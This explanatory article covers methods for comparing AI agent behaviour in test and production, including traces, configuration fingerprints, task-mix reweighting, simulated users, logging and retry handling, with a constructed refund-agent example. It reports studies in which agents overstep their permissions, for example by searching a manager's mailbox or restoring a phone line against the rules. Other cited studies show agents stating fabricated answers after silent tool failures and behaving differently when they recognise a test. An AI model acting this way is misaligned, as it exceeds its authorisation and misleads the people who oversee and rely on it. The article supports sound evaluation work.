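# Comparing AI agent behaviour in test and production environments

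## What it means for an agent to behave differently in production

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process payments, and they test each new version before giving it access to real accounts. Production is the setting where an agent does real work on live systems, with real consequences. Any other setting is a test environment. Comparing an agent's behaviour across the two means collecting records of what it did in each and working out whether it acted differently in production.

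Developers release an agent based on its test results, but tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI then built new evaluations from these failures, and reports that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production.

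### One run and its trace

In a constructed example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her £30 back. The agent queries the shop's order database and gets an error. It repeats the query and gets the order, which shows that one £30 kettle was delivered three days ago. It looks up the shop's refund policy, instructs the payment service to return £30 to the customer's card, receives a confirmation number, and writes to tell her that the money is on its way.

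The agent made four tool calls before that message: two to the database, one for the policy and one to the payment service. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, here an order number or an amount. Software then carries out the call and adds the response to the text the model reads before its next step. A run is the whole attempt, from the first instruction to the last action. A trace records the run's model outputs, tool calls, responses and errors in time order, along with the identity (the account or access token) used for each call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and a trace a transcript, and many research papers use "trajectory" for a trace.

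An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the booking has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, therefore adds file changes, process events and network traffic to the record of each tool call. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, also separates the calls an agent proposes from the calls the system executes, since a control may block some calls before they run.

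Huang's paper treats the agent under assessment as a combination of six parts: the model, its prompt, its policy documents, its tools, its permissions, and its environment, which includes the users. A change to any of them may change the agent's runs. Moving from testing to production always changes the environment and often the permissions as well, so an agent can start behaving differently even if the model stays the same.

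### From development to full production

A new version usually passes through several settings on its way to customers. Companies differ in the names, and many skip a step.

| Setting | What the agent receives | What its actions do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A few cases that the developers wrote | Reach stand-in tools or local copies |
| Staging | Test accounts in a copy of the production system | Change test data only |
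| Evaluation sandbox | Fixed tasks with criteria for success, often with a simulated user | Change an isolated environment that starts clean for each run |
| Shadow run | Copies of live requests | Take no effect; the current version serves the user |
| Canary stage | A small share of live requests | Take full effect |
| Full production | All live requests | Take full effect |

A shadow run counts as a test because the agent's actions have no real consequences, even though its inputs are real. Production begins at the canary stage.

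Development data tends to be sparse, and tianpan.co's *Why Your Agent Works in Dev and Panics in Prod* (2026), a practitioner's post, argues that passing tests on such data shows only that the agent handles the easy cases. Staging is closer to production, but a staging copy of a payment system must not make real payments. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how its reliability engineers roll out software, warns that artificial load on a billing system could lead to charges to real customers. Engineers can exclude dangerous operations from the tests, but then those operations go untested.

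Shadow runs solve the problem of unrealistic inputs. In ordinary software, the new version gets a copy of each request, and tools of the kind that Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes compare its responses with those of the current version. Agents are harder to test this way because they act and then read the results of their own actions. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting the agent plan and call tools as usual, but against read-only or simulated endpoints. Suppose the constructed refund agent "pays" £30 in such a run and then looks the order up again. Unless someone has built a simulation that records the payment, the order will still be listed as unrefunded, and the run may then diverge from anything that would happen in production.

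In a canary stage, the new version does real work for the first time, but only a small share of it. Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation, and calls the rest of the service the control.

### Divergence, and what it is not

Divergence is a difference in behaviour between comparable test and production runs. Runs are comparable, roughly, when the same version of the agent is doing the same kind of task, so the main difference between them is the environment. Behaviour means anything a trace can show the agent doing, such as how many requests it sent, how often it retried after an error, which systems it contacted and what authority it used.

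Put a little more formally, let $X$ be some measured feature of a run, such as the number of requests, and let $k$ be a kind of task. The agent diverges on $X$ if

$$P_{\text{prod}}(X \mid k) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X \mid k),$$

that is, if the spread of values across production runs of that kind differs from the spread across test runs. The definition needs whole distributions because single runs differ anyway. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which two runs of one agent on one task go through the same tools in the same order but pass them different arguments. One odd run in production is no divergence.

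Drift is a change in behaviour over time within one environment. If an agent's request count creeps upwards over two months in production, the agent has drifted. If the count in weekly staging runs rises in step, the agent has drifted in both environments but has not diverged between them. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* makes a similar distinction for conventional prediction models. Its "training-serving skew" compares production data with the training data, while its "inference drift" compares production data with earlier production data. In practice, drift can be mistaken for divergence because staging runs normally come before canary runs, and anything that changed in between will look like an effect of the environment. Google's canarying chapter calls before-and-after comparisons risky for this reason.

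The literature on agents uses "drift" in at least four other senses. Tianpan.co's *Eval-Prod Drift* uses it for the gap between the configuration a team tests and the one that serves its customers, which is one way divergence can arise. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use it for an agent overstepping its permissions within a single run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for ordinary variation between repeats of an identical prompt. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for decline over long series of interactions, which the paper simulated.

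A regression occurs when a new version of an agent fails at something the old version could do, whereas divergence occurs when the same version behaves differently in testing and in production. The *Eval-Prod Drift* post suggests a simple way to tell them apart, which is to run the same 20 to 50 easy cases through the test set-up and the live service. A case that passes in testing but fails live points to a mismatch between the two environments, while a case that fails in both points to a regression.

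A low task score compares an agent's runs with a standard, not with its runs in another environment. An agent that mishandles four in ten disputed refunds in both staging and production performs poorly, but its success rate is the same in both.

### Two cases that strain the definition

Some agents behave better in production than in tests. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluator wants) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The company found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. This still counts as divergence. The definition rightly covers differences in either direction, because a test that understates how well an agent behaves is also inaccurate, and might lead a developer to hold back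 a sound version. OpenAI adds that models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in production, so the scores remained useful for ranking models.

An agent may give the same correct answer in both settings but send five times as many requests in production. Whether its behaviour has changed, or only its efficiency, is debatable. There is a reasonable case for disregarding the difference. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not foresee, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. The extra requests may also have a harmless cause, such as customers having ten years of orders when the test accounts had only two.

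But Anthropic's advice is about grading, whereas a finding of divergence records that staging gave a wrong picture of how the agent works, and so of its cost, the load it puts on other systems and the number of chances it has to go wrong. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, points out that identical answers can come from one path that is reliable and another that is fragile and expensive. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund task logs the number of turns and tool calls, and also checks the path by requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity. So the agent with five times the requests has diverged, though whether that matters is a separate judgement.

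### Correct results by the wrong route

Making extra requests is a mild form of the problem. More seriously, an agent can reach a correct result by contacting a system it had no reason to contact, or by using more authority than the task required. Checking only the result would miss both.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues built 648 tasks to measure this, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's permissions. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of runs, but it did so within its permissions in only 39.9%. Most of the tasks could be completed without overstepping, since for 86% of them the researchers saw at least one model do so. They present the benchmark as a stress test. Because every task includes a planted temptation,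 the figures don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

Studies of customer-service tasks support the same conclusion, although these tasks have less temptation built in. Huang examined 456 published runs of a telecom support agent. The benchmark's outcome check failed 231 of them, and adding a rule checker that read the whole trace raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In one run, the agent read that the contract on a phone line had ended, restored the line against the rules, and was scored as a success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied three models on retail and airline support, including returns and refunds, and concluded that 27% to 78% of reported successes involved a breach of procedure. The upper figure deserves some caution because a language model did most of the judging and a manual review of 131 cases found flaws in the benchmark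 itself.

Not every breach is important. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also looks for rule-breaking in runs with perfect outcome scores. In one set of traces, the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but probably hurt nobody. Reading traces can also show that a failure was not the agent's fault. The UK's AI Security Institute analyses them partly because bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving a task, in which case the pass rate alone would understate the agent's abilities.

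All of these studies took place in test environments, and none of them compares tests with production. They show that outcome scores don't measure how an agent reached the outcome, so comparing success rates may not reveal a change in its steps after release. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) suggests one way such a change could happen. In its simulations, agents switched to more powerful tools after a temporary failure, even though a less powerful tool would have been enough. An agent would have no occasion to do this in a staging system whose stand-in services never fail.

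### The constructed refund agent

The hypothetical shop from the kettle example handles 20,000 refund runs a day. Its developers run a new version of the agent 1,000 times in staging. They then start a canary stage, sending the new version 5% of live work, or about 1,000 runs a day.

The work consists of simple and disputed refunds. In a simple refund, what the customer says matches the shop's records, as it did with the kettle. In a disputed refund, the two conflict, as when the customer says a parcel never came but the courier's records show a delivery.

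The agent made a mean of 8 requests per run in staging and 13 in the canary stage. If that gap held at full production, the shop's systems would receive 100,000 more requests a day than expected from the staging figure. The two averages are not enough to identify the cause. It is unclear from them whether every run made about five more requests or a few runs made many more, which kind of refund the extra requests belong to, or whether the two sets of runs were comparable.

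## Which test and production runs can be compared

The constructed refund agent's two averages, 8 requests per run in staging and 13 in the canary stage, are evidence of divergence only if the runs behind them are comparable. Comparable runs need the same agent, a similar mix of tasks, an environment that responds as production would, and the same method of recording. If any of these is missing, a gap can appear even though the agent's behaviour has not changed, and a real change can stay hidden. Developers can correct for some mismatches by calculation afterwards, such as a different mix of tasks, but other mismatches force them to discard the runs.

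### The same agent

The name of an agent does not identify it, and neither does the name of its model. The *Eval-Prod Drift* post by tianpan.co lists seven parts that software assembles afresh for each request:

- the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message)
- the model version and its settings
- the formal definitions of the tools
- the written descriptions of the tools
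- the retrieval settings, which control how the agent looks up documents
- the guardrails, meaning filters and rules that block some inputs or outputs
- any features or experiments switched on for that user

Different teams often release these parts separately, so the test set-up can miss a change. An engineer might fix an urgent problem by editing the live prompt while the test set-up keeps loading the old one from the code repository. Or a company might switch on a shorter style of answer for non-paying users but leave it off in tests, so those users get an agent that nobody has evaluated. The post gives no data on how often this happens.

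A small difference between test and production prompts can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent emailed quarterly updates to clients of an invented Hong Kong asset management firm, while scripted messages from a manager pressed it to reach more people. When the system prompt named the three conditions that a recipient had to meet, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first figure, which matches a condition with fewer messages.) The model, tools, records and pressure were the same. If a company tested with the first prompt and released with the second, the agent would seem to behave well only in tests. The study's only author has a commercial interest in AI governance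 advice, and nearly all the runs used one model.

A configuration fingerprint makes it possible to check for such mismatches automatically. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string and gives a different string if even one character changes. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, hash each component of an agent separately, then compare the list of hashes that the developer declared with the list from the running system. The check passes if, for every component $c$,

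$$h(M_{\text{expected}}[c]) = h(M_{\text{observed}}[c]),$$

where $h$ is the hash function and the two $M$s are the declared and observed configurations. To compare test with production runs, a developer can put the test configuration in place of the declared one. Separate hashes also show where a mismatch lies. In the paper's worked example, five of the six components match and the system prompt does not. Tianpan.co would combine the hashes and version identifiers into one value and attach it to every log line, which makes it easy to group runs. It is worth keeping both the single value and the separate hashes.

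The check covers only the components on the list, so a match does not rule out changes to anything else. Su and colleagues left the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, off their list. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, but the fingerprint still matched every time. It also matched after they added an instruction through the chat template, the fixed format that wraps messages before they reach the model, which changed 78% of outputs. A harmless rewording of the prompt failed the check even though the agent made the same decision on all 120 tasks, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. These were short synthetic tasks on a small open model, so the percentages will not carry over to other agents.

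The list should therefore include the exact text that reaches the model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the order of the tools and the wording of their descriptions influence which tool a model picks, so two set-ups with identical tools can still differ. Recording the version of the code does not replace recording this text. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between models, stored hashes of its prompts and could rebuild those prompts exactly, but the researchers had not archived the source code behind every run, and no single saved version of the code fully specified all the runs.

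Some parts of the set-up should stay out of the fingerprint. If the prompt contains today's date or the customer's name, hashing the finished text will give nearly every run a different fingerprint, so it is better to hash the template and record the inserted values separately. The addresses of stand-in services and the test credentials also need their own fields, because they have to differ from those in production. Customers cannot hash a hosted model, so they have to rely on the provider's version identifier, but Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which a commercial service's behaviour changed substantially within months under the same name. Running the tests close in time to the canary stage reduces the risk that the model changes between them.

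If someone at the constructed shop edited the agent's refund instructions halfway through the first canary day, the runs before and after the edit would have different fingerprints, and only the earlier ones would belong in a comparison with staging. When a mismatch persists, Tianpan.co recommends taking the most common fingerprint from the last 24 hours of production, loading exactly that configuration into the test set-up and running the tests again. This makes the comparison fair again, but to find out which component caused a difference, engineers need crossed re-runs, in which they swap components between the two set-ups.

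### A similar mix of tasks

The mix of tasks can differ between test and production because developers choose the test tasks, while production tasks come from customers. In the constructed example, 80% of the staging runs were simple refunds and 20% were disputed refunds. In the canary stage, the split was 50/50. The agent made 6 requests per simple refund in both settings. For each disputed refund, it made 16 requests in staging and 20 in the canary stage.

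| Constructed refund runs | Simple refunds | Disputed refunds | Mean requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | 80% of runs, 6 requests each | 20% of runs, 16 requests each | 8 |
| Canary stage | 50% of runs, 6 requests each | 50% of runs, 20 requests each | 13 |
| Staging, reweighted to the canary mix | 50% of runs, 6 requests each | 50% of runs, 16 requests each | 11 |

The last row shows what the staging average would have been if staging had contained the same share of disputes as production, which is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 16 = 11$. Of the 5 extra requests in production, 3 (the step from 8 to 11) come from the mix of tasks and would have appeared even if the agent had behaved identically. The other 2 (the step from 11 to 13) come from changes in the agent's behaviour, all of them in disputed refunds.

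Statisticians call this standardisation. If $w_k$ is the share of runs that are of kind $k$, and $m_k$ is the mean number of requests for that kind, the gap between the two averages splits into two sums:

$$\bar m_{\text{prod}} - \bar m_{\text{test}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{prod}} - w_k^{\text{test}}\right) m_k^{\text{test}} + \sum_k w_k^{\text{prod}} \left(m_k^{\text{prod}} - m_k^{\text{test}}\right).$$

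The first sum is the effect of the mix (3 requests per run here), and the second is the effect of behaviour (2 per run). At the constructed shop's full volume of 20,000 runs a day, there would be 60,000 extra requests a day because staging had too few disputes, and 40,000 because the agent handles disputes differently. The shop can deal with the first problem by changing its test set and forecast, so only the second is a reason to investigate the agent.

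The split depends on which mix supplies the weights. If the shop reweighted the canary runs to the staging mix instead, it would get an average of 8.8 and attribute only 0.8 of a request to behaviour. Both calculations are correct, and in both the agent makes four more requests per disputed refund. The production mix is better for predicting load in production, but the figures for each kind of task should appear beside any reweighted average.

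Reweighting also requires sorting the runs using only facts that existed before the agent started. Suppose the shop counted a refund as disputed whenever the agent contacted the courier. If the agent then began contacting couriers about cracked kettles, those simple refunds would count as disputed, and the figures would show only part of the change in the agent's behaviour. Sorting by the customer's message and the shop's records avoids this.

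Reweighting can't fill every gap in the test set. If customers ask for refunds on orders they paid for with two cards, and staging had no such orders, the shop has no staging figure to reweight and can only report that kind of task as untested. Disputed refunds may also be harder in production, perhaps because real orders arrive in several parcels. Some of the two requests that seem to reflect behaviour would then really reflect the mix. Finer categories help, but the 1,000 staging runs included only 200 disputes, and splitting those ten ways would leave about 20 runs in each group.

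### An environment that responds realistically

One unrealistic response can alter the rest of a run. Crashes and error messages at least show up in a trace. Voroshilov found four faults in the asset-manager sandbox that did not, because each produced what looked like a normal answer:

- When the agent wrote a search in a form that the sandbox did not recognise, it got an empty list instead of an error, as if nobody had matched.
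- When the agent misspelled the name of a field, the sandbox ignored that filter and returned the whole database.
- Every request for a client's portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent had no means of noticing its own mistakes.
- The sandbox stored its records in the order it had generated them, with the eligible clients first. A wider search returned only the 50 most compliant records, and the agent could not reach ineligible people whatever it tried.

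The last fault made the agent look safe by removing its opportunities to misbehave. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. The faults invalidated 6 pilot runs and caused another 45 to be discarded, as many runs as in three full conditions of the final study. The sandbox now returns explicit errors, and a script makes fifteen checks before each run.

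Even so, its email tool always reports success, so the study cannot show what the agent does when an email fails to send. Such a script also checks only for faults that someone has thought of.

A silent fault can easily be mistaken for divergence in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the constructed refund agent searches for an order using the wrong date format. Production returns an error, so the agent corrects the date and searches again. Staging returns an empty list, so the agent tells the customer that she has no order. The production run contains more requests because the error gave the agent a chance to recover, not because the agent behaved worse.

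A developer can look for such faults by sending the same read-only queries, including some malformed ones, to both environments and comparing the responses. This tests environment fidelity, which is how closely a test environment's responses match what production would have returned. It does not measure how much poor fidelity affects the agent's behaviour. To measure that, the developer can replay recorded production work and separate forecast errors caused by the environment from those caused by the agent's starting context.

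### Simulated users

Many tests of customer-service agents use another language model to play the customers, because hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from records of real sessions and had them work with new agents on the same requests.

In one pair of sessions, the user wanted a package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. Both agents found that their image-generation tool had failed. One drew the images in code and delivered two files. The other delivered no images, only prompts for the user to paste into another image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often simulated users make this mistake.

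Their main experiment tested whether existing quality checks would catch bad simulated users. They introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or telling the simulated user to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of measures caught six, five and six of the ten. None caught a simulated user told to favour one agent, and all three gave users told to accept broken work higher combined scores than unaltered users. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but were designed in response to these gaps. Their measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at identifying affected groups when half or fewer of the simulated users had been told to approve broken work.

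Simulated users can raise or lower request counts. A simulated customer who accepts £20 for a £30 kettle ends the run before the agent has to correct itself. One who volunteers the courier's tracking number saves the agent a lookup. Zhou and colleagues saw simulated users volunteer information in software tasks too. One simulator put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, and in one session it identified the programming mistake and the fix. But their unaltered simulated users took more turns than real users, which would tend to lengthen a run.

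One of their measures would suit the refund agent. It is the share of user replies that are negative just after an agent error, minus the share that are negative at other times. Real customers should be noticeably more critical after an error. If the simulated customers in staging are not, the staging runs probably end too easily, and a higher request count in production may come from customers who object.

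### What each record shows and misses

Developers can reconstruct a run from several kinds of record, but each leaves something out. The agent's own trace is the fullest account of what the model did, and in the tracing system described by the software company Red Hat, it also includes the time each step took. But this kind of trace covers only the software that developers have set up to report to it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) explains that a tool may start another program or contact another service without the trace showing it, and that a command's presence in the trace doesn't prove that it ran. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a single shell command, an instruction typed straight to the operating system, can hide an agent's activity.

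Network logs cover some of that missing activity. They show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, whether or not the agent's software reported it. They usually don't record the reason for a connection, and encryption hides its content. If several runs share a machine, the log may not show which of them made the connection. The logs also cover only the company's own systems, so when an agent calls a tool on someone else's server, they record the call but not what the server does next.

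An identity provider checks who an agent is and issues its access tokens. Its logs show which identity asked for a token, what permissions the token carried and whether the provider granted it. They generally do not show what the agent did with the token, because one token may cover many calls. An agent that uses a long-lived key may bypass the provider. Still, these logs hold information that traces often lack. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a vendor's post, notes that the standard trace fields for an agent's identity and version show which software ran but not who authorised it.

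Comparing one kind of record from staging with another kind from production can suggest a difference in the agent's behaviour where there is none. Suppose the constructed shop's live payment tool contacts a fraud-checking service each time it makes a refund. For each refund, the agent's trace contains one call and the network log contains two connections. If the shop took its staging count from traces and its canary count from network logs, each refund would appear to need one more request in the canary than in staging.

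### Sampling, redaction and field names

Two environments can keep the same kind of record but miss different amounts of activity. Wong and Chen tested a collector that takes snapshots of the programs running on a machine, using a program that lasted about 16 milliseconds. The collector recorded the program in 18 of 30 runs when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. A company that used the 20-millisecond setting in staging and the 500-millisecond setting in production would conclude that its agent had stopped starting such programs, even if it hadn't.

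Companies also save storage by keeping only some production traces, often favouring those with errors. Suppose 5% of the constructed refund runs contain an error in both environments. Staging keeps every trace, while production keeps the traces of all runs with errors and one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 production runs, the shop would have traces for 50 with errors and 95 without, so errors would seem to affect about a third of runs. The shop can correct this by weighting each trace by the number of runs it represents, so that each of the 95 counts as ten, but only if someone has recorded the sampling rule.

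Recording can change a run by slowing it down. Wong and Chen's collector increased median running time by 62% to 409% across three workloads that involved many files and short programs. Zheng and colleagues reported an average increase of only 2.9% with a different method, in a small trial on three coding tasks. If a developer uses a slow recorder only in staging, it may make some calls time out that would not in production, and the agent may repeat them.

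Redaction, the removal of private data from logs, can make different actions look alike. If the constructed agent looks up orders 4471 and 4472, and production logs replace both numbers with the same blank, the two lookups look like one request and a retry. Applying the same redaction in both environments makes the comparison fair but hides the difference in both. It is better to use a secret key to replace each value with its own code, so that the same order always gets the same code and outsiders cannot recover the number.

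Mismatched field names can also cause errors. Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of its conventions for generative AI renamed the field that holds the model provider, and version 1.41 split the record of an agent call into two types. *OpenTelemetry's Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* states that existing recording software keeps using the older version by default. If a team switches only staging to the new names, a search using the new provider field will find nothing in production. In May 2026, Greptime described the conventions as still in development, with no public date for a stable version.

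### A common record

The solution is to convert the records from both environments to one format before counting anything. One starting point is *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework that records identifiers, a timestamp and the agent's name for each event. For operations, it also records the method, status, duration and a summary of the result. Comparing environments requires several more fields.

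| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, step number and parent step | Puts steps in order and joins records from different sources |
| Environment and configuration fingerprint | Identifies test and production runs of the same agent |
| Kind of task, assigned before the run | Allows reweighting by task mix |
| Start and end time of each step | Shows delays and overlapping calls |
| Type of step, and whether the agent only proposed it, a control blocked it or the system executed it | Separates attempts from actions |
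| Destination, as host and operation | Shows which systems the agent contacted and what it asked of them |
| Identity and credential scope | Shows whose authority the agent used and what it permitted |
| Result: success, error, refusal or no answer | Makes it possible to recognise retries |
| Coded versions of the arguments and response | Reveals repeated requests without exposing customer data |
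| How the run ended | Marks runs that stopped at a time or step limit |
| Source of the record, software version, sampling rule and redaction rule | Exposes differences in recording |

Mistakes with these fields can reverse a result. In Voroshilov's study, the analysis at first counted emails blocked by a safety control as sent, which inverted the findings about which controls worked. The study also stopped runs at 120 steps, or at 40 in a cheaper replication, and marked those that hit the limit. Without that mark, a run cut off at 40 steps would look like one that finished in 40, and the agent would seem to need fewer steps in an environment with a lower limit.

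The run identifier is the hardest field to fill in, because it has to reach systems outside the agent's own software. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write a separate log of spans, the timed steps of a trace. An engineer has to join these logs to follow one request between agents, which would be easier if the agents passed an identifier along with the request. Without an identifier, software can match records by time and content, but it risks matching the wrong ones. Wong and Chen built a tool that links a command in the trace to a program on the machine only if exactly one candidate fits. As they intended, it made no link when several fitted. But when the collector had missed the real program and one similar program remained, the tool could link the command to that program instead. A wrong match adds another run's actions to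 the run, instead of leaving a visible gap as an unmatched record would.

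## Request counts and retry patterns

The constructed refund agent made more requests per disputed refund in the canary stage (20) than in staging (16), even after reweighting for the mix of tasks. The four extra requests could be new steps or retries of failed steps. Retrying a lookup does little harm, but retrying a payment may refund a customer twice.

### What to count, and per what

Developers can count an agent's activity in model calls (which get the next step from the language model), tool calls, or network requests between machines. The totals differ because one model call can produce several tool calls, and one tool call can trigger several network requests, to different services or to the same one. In the refund example, a request means a tool call that the system executed.

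The level at which calls are counted can reverse a comparison. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents tasks such as billing customers and sending emails, in a sandbox whose services sometimes timed out or returned errors. In one condition, software between the model and the tools silently retried failed calls up to three times. The mean number of tool calls per run fell from 8.7 to 6.6. But among runs with a fault, the share in which every action happened exactly once also fell, from 72% to 50%, because the hidden retries repeated actions that had already taken effect. Counting only tool calls would have made the agent seem more efficient.

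A count also needs a denominator. If the constructed agent had settled 60% of disputed refunds in staging and 80% in the canary stage, it would still have made more requests per run on these refunds in the canary stage (20 versus 16), but fewer per completed refund (25 versus about 27). Requests per minute depend mainly on how quickly the work arrives. If the shop finished its 1,000 staging runs in an hour, they produced about 133 requests a minute, while the 1,000 canary runs, spread over a day, produced about 9. Requests per run are the best starting point for comparing behaviour. Requests per completed task are better for estimating cost, and requests per minute for estimating the load on a service.

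Published failure rates also depend on how retries are counted. *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal*, a post by the vendor Aident AI, reports a success rate of 78.3% over 13 days in August 2026. The company grouped events by execution identifier and kept only the last outcome for each, so a call that failed and then succeeded under the same identifier counts as one success. The figure therefore doesn't show how often individual attempts fail.

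### Long tails and capped runs

A mean of 20 requests per disputed run could mean that every run makes 20, or that nine runs in ten make 16, as in staging, while the tenth gets stuck and makes 56. The shop needs the median and the high percentiles to distinguish these cases. In the first case, the median and the 95th percentile (the value that 95% of runs do not exceed) are both 20. In the second, the median is 16 and the 95th percentile is 56. An even increase would suggest that something affects every dispute, whereas a long tail would suggest a problem with particular orders.

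Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends looking at the distribution of response times as well as the average. In its worked example, 5% of requests never finish. Each occupies one of the system's 1,000 workers until a 100-second deadline, so the workers run out and about 80% of all requests fail. Engineers who watched only the average could easily miss the cause.

Estimating a high percentile precisely requires many runs. The constructed shop has 200 disputed runs from staging, so only about two lie above the 99th percentile, and a confidence interval for that percentile would be wide.

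Step limits can also distort the mean. If the canary stage stopped runs at 40 requests, each stuck run would count as 40 instead of 56, and the mean would fall from 20 to 18.4 without any improvement in the agent. The shop should report the share of runs that hit the limit, here 10%, with the other figures. If the two environments have different limits, it can apply the lower one to both sets of records before comparing them.

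### What counts as a retry

A retry is a further attempt at an operation that failed, was refused or gave no clear answer. To count retries automatically, software needs a rule for recognising the same operation when its arguments have changed slightly. One possible rule is to compare the fields that identify what a request is meant to achieve, which Li's sandbox lists for each tool. For a refund, those fields could be the order number and the item. If the payment service rejects a £30 refund for a kettle and the agent tries £20 for the same kettle, the second call is a retry, while a refund for a different order is a new operation.

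A repeat after a successful call, such as checking a parcel's status again an hour later, is not a retry and deserves its own count. An agent may repeat a call because it doubts the answer, and a lack of such repeats can be a bad sign. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail on purpose while agents worked on tasks with known answers. Some tools returned incomplete or garbled data without reporting an error. In 91% of these runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended with it stating a wrong answer as fact. A retry count would not have revealed this problem, because the tools reported no errors.

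When a fault never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. This does not show that retrying reduces fabrication, because incomplete data never produces a visible failure, so runs with that fault fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

What a retry implies depends on the response that came before it.

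| Response to the first attempt | Example | What a repeat can do | Suitable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | The order database is busy | Succeed | Wait, then retry a limited number of times |
| Ambiguous result | A payment request times out | Pay a second time | Retry with the same idempotency key, or find out what happened |
| Refusal of permission | The agent's token does not allow refunds | Nothing, unless someone changes the permission | Stop and report the refusal |

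Some error messages describe a mistake in the request, such as a date in the wrong format. The agent should then correct the mistake and try again, so a retry with changed arguments may be a sign of good behaviour.

### Retries after a temporary error

Retrying is the right response to a temporary error if the operation is safe to repeat, but agents often give up too soon. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that five of six small to medium-sized open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. They also showed that the same error text could lead to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation, for example inside the tool's response or in a new message after it. The retry rate may therefore differ between test and production if the software presents errors differently,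 even with the same model and the same errors.

Retries can also make an overload worse. Google gives the example of a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry these a second later on top of the new requests, so the service receives 10,200, then 10,300, and so on. A canary stage with 5% of the work adds little load, so retries that a service absorbs at that stage could still overload it at full production.

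Exponential backoff reduces this risk by lengthening the wait after each failure. In one common form, software chooses the wait before retry $n$ at random between zero and

$$\min\left(w_{\max},\; w_0 \, 2^{\,n-1}\right),$$

where $w_0$ is the initial limit and $w_{\max}$ the longest wait allowed. The random element, called jitter, stops clients that failed at the same moment from all retrying together. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes backoff with jitter and a retry quota as the default for Amazon's client libraries. Google recommends a cap on retries for each request and a budget for the whole server, such as 60 retries a minute, after which requests simply fail. If these settings differ between staging and production, the counts may differ too.

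### Retries after an ambiguous result

A timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time. Suppose the constructed agent tells the payment service to refund £30, the call times out, and the order record shows no refund. The refund may never have started, the service may still be processing it, or the customer may already have the money while the record is out of date. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) evaluates an agent's decision against all three possibilities, because the agent cannot tell which is true. Applying this method to the refund gives the following totals.

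| Agent's next step | Payment never started | Payment still processing | Paid, but record out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Retries with a new key or none | £30 | £60 | £60 |
| Stops and reports the uncertainty | £0 | £30 | £30 |

The key in the table is an idempotency key, a unique string sent with a request. A service that supports these keys carries out the request once and returns the original result for any repeat. In *Advanced error handling*, the payments company Stripe advises customers to retry after a failed connection with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. Stripe returns an error if the parameters have changed. It can remove keys after 24 hours, and it treats a repeat with a removed key as a new request.

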